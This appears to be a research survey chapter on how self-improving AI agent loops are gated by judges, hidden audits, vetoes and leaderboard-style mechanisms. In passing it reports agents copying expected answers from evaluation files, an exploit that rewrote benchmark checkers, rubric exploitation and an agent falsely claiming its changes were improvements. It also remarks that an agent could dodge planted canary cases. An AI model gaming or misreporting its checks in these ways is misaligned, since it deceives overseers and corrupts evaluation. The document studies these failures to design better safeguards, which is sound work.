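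A separate test of paper writing, with a weaker model, shows why a builder might want to replace evaluators. With a fixed reviewer, all 75 of the writer's validation papers were eventually accepted, and the best reviewer in that run was 78% accurate on the labelled papers. With replacement and the other safeguards, the best reviewer was 95% accurate, though this estimate is uncertain by about ten points. The writer's own reviewer still accepted 90% of its papers, so replacement had not made the reviewer highly selective.

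The moving standard is easiest to see in the attempt to correct reviewers that were too lenient on AI-written papers. After each replacement, the system collected the AI-written papers the old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of AI-written papers and 32% of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues describe it as equally strict on both. But half of the human-written papers had originally been accepted, and its accuracy on the human-written papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the best reviewer from the fixed search. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the two sets of papers are equally good, which nobody had checked. Some of the AI-written papers the system taught reviewers to reject may have deserved acceptance.

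Labelled examples limit this kind of drift. Iacob and colleagues prove that if each evaluator's estimated accuracy is within η of its true accuracy on the labelled set, a replacement can lower true accuracy by at most 2η, so an error of two percentage points allows a loss of up to four. The guarantee covers only the labelled set. A reviewer can get better at judging human-written papers while getting worse at judging the AI-written ones that the search produces, so the test can miss output drift.

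### Rewriting without any comparison

Agents also rewrite their own instructions without a judge, which shows what happens when a gate accepts every change. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, asked six models to find problems in expert-written skills and improve the skills. Each model did this 30 times, starting each time from its latest version, without seeing a task, test result or verdict. The researchers then gave the rewritten skills to agents running on the same models.

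On SkillsBench, which has 87 tasks with automatic checks, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after one rewrite of the skills, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. Every model did worse than with the original skills. On a set of logic questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as with no skill. On medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% that models reached without a skill.

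To find out what the rewriting had removed, Guo and colleagues had each model write ten skills from a one-sentence description of the topic. They divided the expert's skill into items, such as list entries and blocks of code, and checked which items also appeared in the model's own ten. After 30 rewrites, 84.2% of the items found in all ten had survived, but only 23.1% of those found in none. The rewriting had mostly removed material that the models would not have written themselves. A language model did the matching, and repeating it with a second model on a sample of tasks showed a similar gap.

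On SkillsBench, restoring the lost expert-only items recovered most of the lost pass rate, about twice as much as restoring the other lost items. Guo and colleagues also tried leaving the original text unchanged, marking the expert-only items, and adding an instruction for the agent to include them in its plan. This raised the pass rate 4.8 points above that of the original skills.

Guo and colleagues didn't test whether a comparator would have stopped the decline. A self-paired comparator might not have, because it shares the writer's idea of what a skill should contain and may also favour familiar text. The losses between rounds 5 and 30 were also only about 0.15 points per rewrite, too small for a gate that compares each child with its parent on three examples to detect. If the gate also compared each child with the expert's original, the difference would be 14.6 points by round 30.

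## What external checks prevent and what they miss

An external check can catch losses that a comparator misses. Suppose someone compares 30 of the summarizer's outputs with their source documents each round and marks each one accurate or inaccurate. How much these marks help depends on where the builder uses them.

### Five uses for the same marks

The builder can keep the marks out of the loop and use them only to track accuracy, as Zhou did with known answers to mathematics problems. This can reveal a growing gap between the comparator's judgments and actual accuracy, but the loop continues until someone acts on the result. If the builder instead uses the marks to veto changes, the loop rejects any new prompt that makes the summaries less accurate, even if the comparator prefers it.

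In a loop that trains weights, the builder can replace some of the comparator's verdicts with the marks, so that true labels make up part of the reward. The builder can also use the marks as a reference set, adjusting the comparator's instructions or weights until its verdicts match them. Or the builder can save the marks for the end and use them to select the final prompt, as Liu and colleagues did even in the variant meant to run without a reward.

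| Use of the marks | Effect on a loop that is diverging | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden audit | Reveals the divergence | Someone has to act on it |
| Veto | Stops losses that the check can detect | Small losses pass |
| Labels in the reward | Slow or stop it, depending on their share | The loop needs new labels every round |
| Reference set | Corrects the comparator, which may slow or prevent it | New outputs may differ from the reference examples |
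| Final selection | Doesn't stop it, but can recover an earlier version | A good version must still be in the pool |

### How many true labels keep the error bounded

The simple error model from the previous section shows why the share of true labels matters. Suppose a share s of each update comes from an unbiased check that adds no error, and the rest behaves as before. The comparator's error then follows

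eₜ₊₁ = (1 − s)(a × eₜ + c)

It stays bounded if (1 − s)a is below 1, so s, the share of each update that comes from the check, must exceed 1 − 1/a. If a = 1.2, that share must be at least 17%. If a = 1.4, which roughly fits Zhu and colleagues' stress tests, it must be at least 29%.

The error also settles at a lower level when more of each update comes from the external check. With a = 1.2 and c = 0.02, it settles at 0.40 when 20% of each update comes from the check, 0.09 at 30%, and 0.025 at 50%. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured a and c for a real comparator.

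*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a result for a related problem, in which a model retrains on its own selected outputs. In each round the model produces K outputs at a time, and a chooser picks one using a version of the Bradley–Terry rule. If the model trains only on the chosen outputs, its average reward rises to the maximum and its outputs lose all variation in reward. When the researchers selected generated images by the probability a classifier assigned to the airplane class, the model ended up producing almost nothing but airplanes.

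Mixing in reference data limits this drift. If each round uses λ parts of chosen outputs to one part of reference data, and λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence between the model and the reference data never exceeds

−ln(1 − λ(K − 1))

For pairwise choices, K = 2, so λ must be below 1 and more than half of the training data must come from the reference set. If two thirds of the data comes from that set, the bound is 0.69 nats. With four candidates per choice, more than three quarters of the data must come from the reference set.

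These shares are much higher than 17%, but the two results are compatible. The theorem gives a condition that guarantees stability, and a loop may be stable without meeting it. The theorem also bounds how far the outputs move from the reference data, whereas the error model tracks how often the comparator is wrong.

The reference data in the theorem don't have to be correct, either. Ferbach and colleagues point out that saved outputs from the initial model also stabilize the loop. A summarizer retrained partly on its own old summaries would stay close to them, including their wrong figures.

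The theorem assumes that the chooser's preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that change along with the model. Reference data still have a stabilizing effect, but choosing them becomes a design decision because they influence where the model and the preferences settle.

### A veto the agent can't see

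*Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared loops with and without an external veto. Agents had ten rounds to improve programs that play Atari games, and each agent judged its own program with tests it wrote, not with a comparator. Without any protection, all 35 pairings of model and game ended with self-test scores of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random.

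The veto ran the parent and child programs on hidden games and rejected a child that did clearly worse. The agent learned only whether the gate had accepted its program. The results come from a separate hidden evaluation that never influenced the loop. The table shows average scores for four models on the game Breakout, where random play scores 1.7 and a human reference player scores 30.5. Each loop made the same number of proposals.

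| Gate | Final score | Loss from the highest earlier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| The agent's own tests | 13.9 | 0.5 |
| Hidden audit with a veto | 15.4 | 0.4 |

About four fifths of the gain came from a gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the old program when a new one failed. The external evidence added only 1.5 points, which could be chance in a trial this small. In a larger experiment, the hidden audit beat the agent's own tests for all five models that completed both, sometimes by a factor of two or more, but the loops made different numbers of proposals.

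Hiding audit scores from the agents also seemed to help. When Guo and colleagues told the agents their audit scores after a rejection, five of six models ended with lower average scores and one with the same score. Each average came from three runs, and the results varied widely.

The audit sometimes ranked programs wrongly. In one run it accepted a child program with a higher audit score than its parent (14.2, up from 12.7) but a lower true score (13.8, down from 17.6). The gate then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the loop kept the worse program.

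A veto can also let a series of small losses through. To avoid rejecting children because of noise, the gate accepts a score slightly below the parent's. If it allows a drop of 5% each time, ten accepted drops can take a score from 100 to 60. Comparing each child with both its parent and the best earlier version would prevent this.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see:

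false-rejection rate + false-acceptance rate ≥ 1 − TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probability of a visible event after a good edit and its probability after a bad one. Suppose 80% of good edits and 70% of bad ones produce confident summaries, and nothing else visible distinguishes them. TV is then 0.1, so the rates of rejecting good edits and accepting bad ones add up to at least 0.9, barely better than the total of 1 from flipping a coin. The same limit applies to a comparator, however capable, if what it reads doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones.

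### When the output doesn't show whether it worked

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested an agent that edited a web page to win more sign-ups from simulated users. The agent claimed that all 54 of its changes were improvements, but 56% of them brought no gain or reduced sign-ups.

In one version of the loop, a stronger model decided whether to accept each change. It read the new page and every difference from the old one, so it was close to a comparator. Of the changes it accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. The loop started from an average of 33 sign-ups and reached 77 when it accepted every change, 87 with the model as judge, and 113 with a gate that counted actual sign-ups.

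The same judge accepted nothing by mistake on a second task, where success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check by reading the page. This supports Park and Choi's explanation that the judge lacked information rather than ability. The first result partly follows from the study's design, though, because the simulated users followed a formula that the judge had no way to learn. The study is also a pilot, with three runs of six rounds per gate.

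The external gate kept its advantage even when the agent saw no detailed scores and learned only whether the gate had accepted its change. The agent still reached 110 sign-ups. Along with the Atari results, this suggests that a builder can keep test scores secret with little loss in performance.

### Undoing a change after it goes live

If a bad edit gets through the gate, the builder may still be able to reverse it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) tested this on simulated airline customer service. Restoring a saved copy of the old prompt returned the agent to its earlier behaviour, within normal variation. When a model instead had to write a prompt to undo the change, the share of tasks that ended differently from before was 16 percentage points higher than normal variation would explain.

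Even restoring the original prompts exactly doesn't undo what the agent did while the edited prompts were live, such as any refunds it wrongly issued. During that time, the edits altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation.

A gate can also stop working without any visible fault. On Wang and Qi's platform, a language model scored training data for diversity, with instructions to lower the score if a few tasks dominated. The deployed version returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were. They recommend testing a gate by removing the property it is supposed to measure and checking whether its score changes.

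### Mechanical checks that outrank the judge

In the production loops that Wahi describes, a model judge reviews proposed prompt edits but can't approve one alone. Let M be 1 if an edit passes a set of mechanical checks, T be 1 if the judge approves it, and R be the measured pass rate on training cases. The system applies the edit only if

M = 1 and T = 1

and keeps it only if

R(edited prompt) ≥ R(current prompt)

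The mechanical checks limit the size of an edit, look for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that the prompt still produces output in the required format. An edit that fails any of these checks is rejected, even if the judge approves it.

Wahi adopted this order after an earlier prototype went wrong. The prototype was a loop designed to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, by bringing its scores closer to reference scores. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge began writing text that the scoring program couldn't read. The program silently recorded a 3 for every rating. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop promoted the broken judge, and only a human audit caught it.

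A judge that always gives 3 can have a lower average error than a real judge because 3 is in the middle of the scale. If the reference scores are 2, 3 and 4, a lenient judge that gives 4, 4 and 5 has an average error of 1.33, while a constant 3 has an average error of 0.67. The reference scores in Wahi's case may have been good, but the program that applied them was faulty, so the reliability of an external check also depends on the code that runs it.

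In another case, a program that converted lawyers' comments into labels wrongly marked some contracts as compliant. The agent correctly reported that one contract lacked required tax clauses, and the evaluation counted this as a mistake. The optimizer then removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, even though they were correct and applied to every later contract. In a one-off test, the bad label would have produced only one wrong score.

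Over about 50 rounds, Wahi counts 13 occasions when the safeguards blocked or reversed a change. In six of them, the judge had approved an edit that then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. These six cases are good evidence that testing an edit catches mistakes that reading it misses.

The other seven are less convincing. One is the deleted rubric, which the gate had promoted. Two were edits that exceeded the gate's limit on examples, but the optimizer's instructions had allowed more. There was also no comparison run without the safeguards, so their overall benefit is unknown.

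Wahi is the only author and can't release the systems, which all use one model family. Most of the test suites have fewer than 20 cases. In the contract suites that produce free text, a model judge also decides whether each case passes, so the final measurement there isn't fully external. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by an encouraging 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases, though the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

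Running the tests also took about 45 million tokens in that run, while diagnosing failures, writing the edit and reviewing it took about 15,000.

### Keeping the check out of reach

An agent that can read or alter its test has an easier way to pass than doing the task. Some of Wahi's agents found saved evaluation files and copied the expected answers. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, while the same agent without access to the files scored 68%.

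The copying was discovered because the set accidentally included a case with an absurd expected answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent could still avoid detection by deliberately failing the planted case.

Well-known public benchmarks have had similar weaknesses. *Veritas* (2026), a paper on writing checks for agent tasks, cites an exploit that scored 100% on three widely used coding benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official checking programs ran in an environment that the agent could modify, and they accepted whatever results it produced.

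Some recent systems keep the test outside the part that evolves. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that the agent can't edit and that requires more than old tests to approve a change. With this gate, a small model's accuracy on held-out tasks rose from 20% to 70%. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite even the procedure that produces their future versions but kept the evaluation fixed. The gains carried over to held-out tasks in paper review and robotics.

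### Calibrating a judge on ten examples

Many tasks have too few labels to test every edit. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a small set of labels to build the judge instead. Their system combines small detectors, each for one kind of defect, into a metric and evolves the combination until it agrees with ten reference examples. It also favours metrics that fit the consensus on unlabelled outputs. A second set of labelled examples, held out from the search, serves as an audit.

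The audit is necessary because ten examples are easy to match by luck. If each example is either good or bad, a detector that guesses at random gets at least nine right about 1% of the time. Among 100 such detectors, there is a 66% chance that at least one will do so.

Zhang and colleagues let this metric evolve alongside an agent's skills. On programming, database queries and report writing, the agent improved 88% to 110% as much as it did when the same loop used true answers or the best available rubric. When they removed the safeguards tied to the reference examples, the metric collapsed into a detector that no longer distinguished anything useful. A few labels can therefore be very useful if they constrain the judge throughout the loop.

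On the report-writing task, the agent's skills evolved to exploit the rubric, which a separate judge detected. A single detector fixed the problem, and a judge with knowledge of the task then preferred the evolved reports to the original ones in 77% of the pairs where it chose a winner. This approach is still limited for reports because the evidence of improvement is another model's preference, whereas improvements in programming and database queries can be confirmed against true answers.

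### A good test of versions can be a bad test of edits

A judge can rank agents well in general and still misjudge the edits that a self-improvement loop proposes. *When Better Gets Worse* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls the relevant property "improvement fidelity". It is high when the agent's proposed changes that look better in the test are also better after deployment.

A test can rank versions of an agent almost perfectly and still approve the wrong changes. Suppose 100 versions have true scores evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and a test scores them all correctly except for one neighbouring pair, whose scores it swaps. The test's average error is only 0.0002. But if the agent keeps proposing to move from the better of those two versions to the worse, the test wrongly approves every time. A self-improvement loop mostly compares close neighbours, so a high overall rank correlation is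 weak evidence that the test will approve the right changes.

Deployment can also change the situation that the test was meant to represent. In a simplified poker game, 2.5% of apparent improvements turned out to be harmful when opponents had one step to adapt, and 51.7% did when they had eight. In 51 of 90 decisions across three multi-agent settings, none of the versions that looked best in the test were among those that were actually best. The summarizer could have a similar problem if readers come to trust its summaries and stop opening the original documents, because omissions that used to be harmless would then mislead them.

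A builder who can run only a few realistic tests should use them where they could change the decision. For each proposed change, Wang and colleagues estimate how much a realistic test would reduce the expected loss from choosing wrongly, then divide this by the cost of the test. In a driving simulation with eight candidates, this rule gave an average loss of 0.0055, compared with 0.0435 when the same number of tests was spread evenly. It also helped substantially in one poker game, but the gain was small in another and unclear in the third setting. All the experiments used simulations, and none used a language model as judge.

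### Using the same test too often

Even an accurate, secret test becomes misleading if a loop uses it to choose among many versions. Suppose 50 prompts all produce accurate summaries 60% of the time, and the builder tests each prompt on 30 documents. If their errors are independent, the highest score will average about 79%, nearly 20 points too high. With 300 documents, it would still be about six points too high.

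Real versions share many errors, because a document that is hard for the parent is often hard for the child too. If their test scores had a correlation of 0.75, the 20-point excess would shrink to about 10 points.

An inflated score does no direct harm when the prompts are equally good, but noise also makes a better prompt hard to find. Suppose 49 of the prompts are right 60% of the time and one is right 70% of the time. With independent errors, the better prompt has only a 15% chance of winning the 30-document test, compared with a 2% chance of being picked at random. Testing the chosen prompt on fresh documents would correct its inflated score but would not identify the better prompt.

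Wang and Qi saw signs of this in their airline experiment. Even when a fully reliable check selected the best of eight candidates, the winner's score on the training tasks was 0.20 higher than on held-out tasks. The result fell just short of statistical significance, and they didn't find it in a second domain.

The problem gets worse when the agent sees its scores and can build on them. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies public leaderboards in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit repeatedly against the same hidden labels. A contestant can submit random answers to yes-or-no questions, keep the submissions that score above 50%, and combine them by majority vote. Each kept submission matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 random submissions against 4,000 labels, the combined answers should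 score about 61% on the leaderboard but be right only half the time on new questions.

The Ladder mechanism limits how much a contestant can learn from each submission. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the contestant learns almost nothing from a small chance gain. On an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies it by ten. Under the Ladder, the guaranteed limit on the error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, so the same change raises the limit by about 26%.

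In another version, the required margin is the standard error of the difference between the two sets of results. Suppose a new prompt changes the outcome on six of the 30 documents. If it fixes five summaries and spoils one, accuracy rises by 13 points, exceeding the standard error of eight, so the gate reports an improvement. If it fixes four and spoils two, the gain of seven points is too small.

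The Ladder doesn't make a small test reliable. Its guarantee covers the worst case and is loose. With 50 versions, 4,000 test items and a margin of ten points, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the reported best score is within about 21 points of the truth. With 30 items, it guarantees nothing. The mechanism did much better than its guarantee in Blum and Hardt's simulated attack.

Parallel searches make the problem harder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data sufficient to keep the Ladder accurate grows in proportion to the number of accounts using it. Ten branches of an agent that each keep their own best score on the same test would count as ten accounts. Having them share one best score should reduce the leakage, but a branch would then get no feedback until it beat that score.

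Reusing a test doesn't always cause visible harm. Blum and Hardt reanalysed 1,785 submissions to a real competition on judging photo quality and found little overfitting. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether a new version clearly beats the last are following something like the Ladder. A loop that accepts every tiny gain lacks this protection.

### What a check leaves out

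A veto can prevent regressions only in what is measured. If the person checking the summaries looks only at figures, an edit that raises the share of correct figures from 90% to 92% but drops the authors' caveats from most summaries will pass. The comparator may even score the new summaries higher because they sound more confident.

In the sign-up experiment, the agent removed the step that asked new users to confirm their email address, and the external gate accepted this because it counted only sign-ups. The model judge had objected to such a change because it would bring in unverified accounts. The judge caught a problem that the external check missed, which is a good reason to let either one block an edit, even though the judge will also block some good edits.

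Errors in a check can raise the comparator's error by more than the check's own error rate. In the error model, with a = 1.2, c = 0.02 and 30% of each update coming from a perfect check, the comparator's error settles at 0.09. If 10% of the check's labels are wrong and those errors carry into the updates, the comparator's error settles at 0.28.

The people running a check may also not realize how little it covers. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an evaluation in which, to save money, evaluators were shown only the beginning and end of long answers. An audit found that, for long research reports, they had typically seen about 6% of the text. When they were given the full text of the same reports, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.79.
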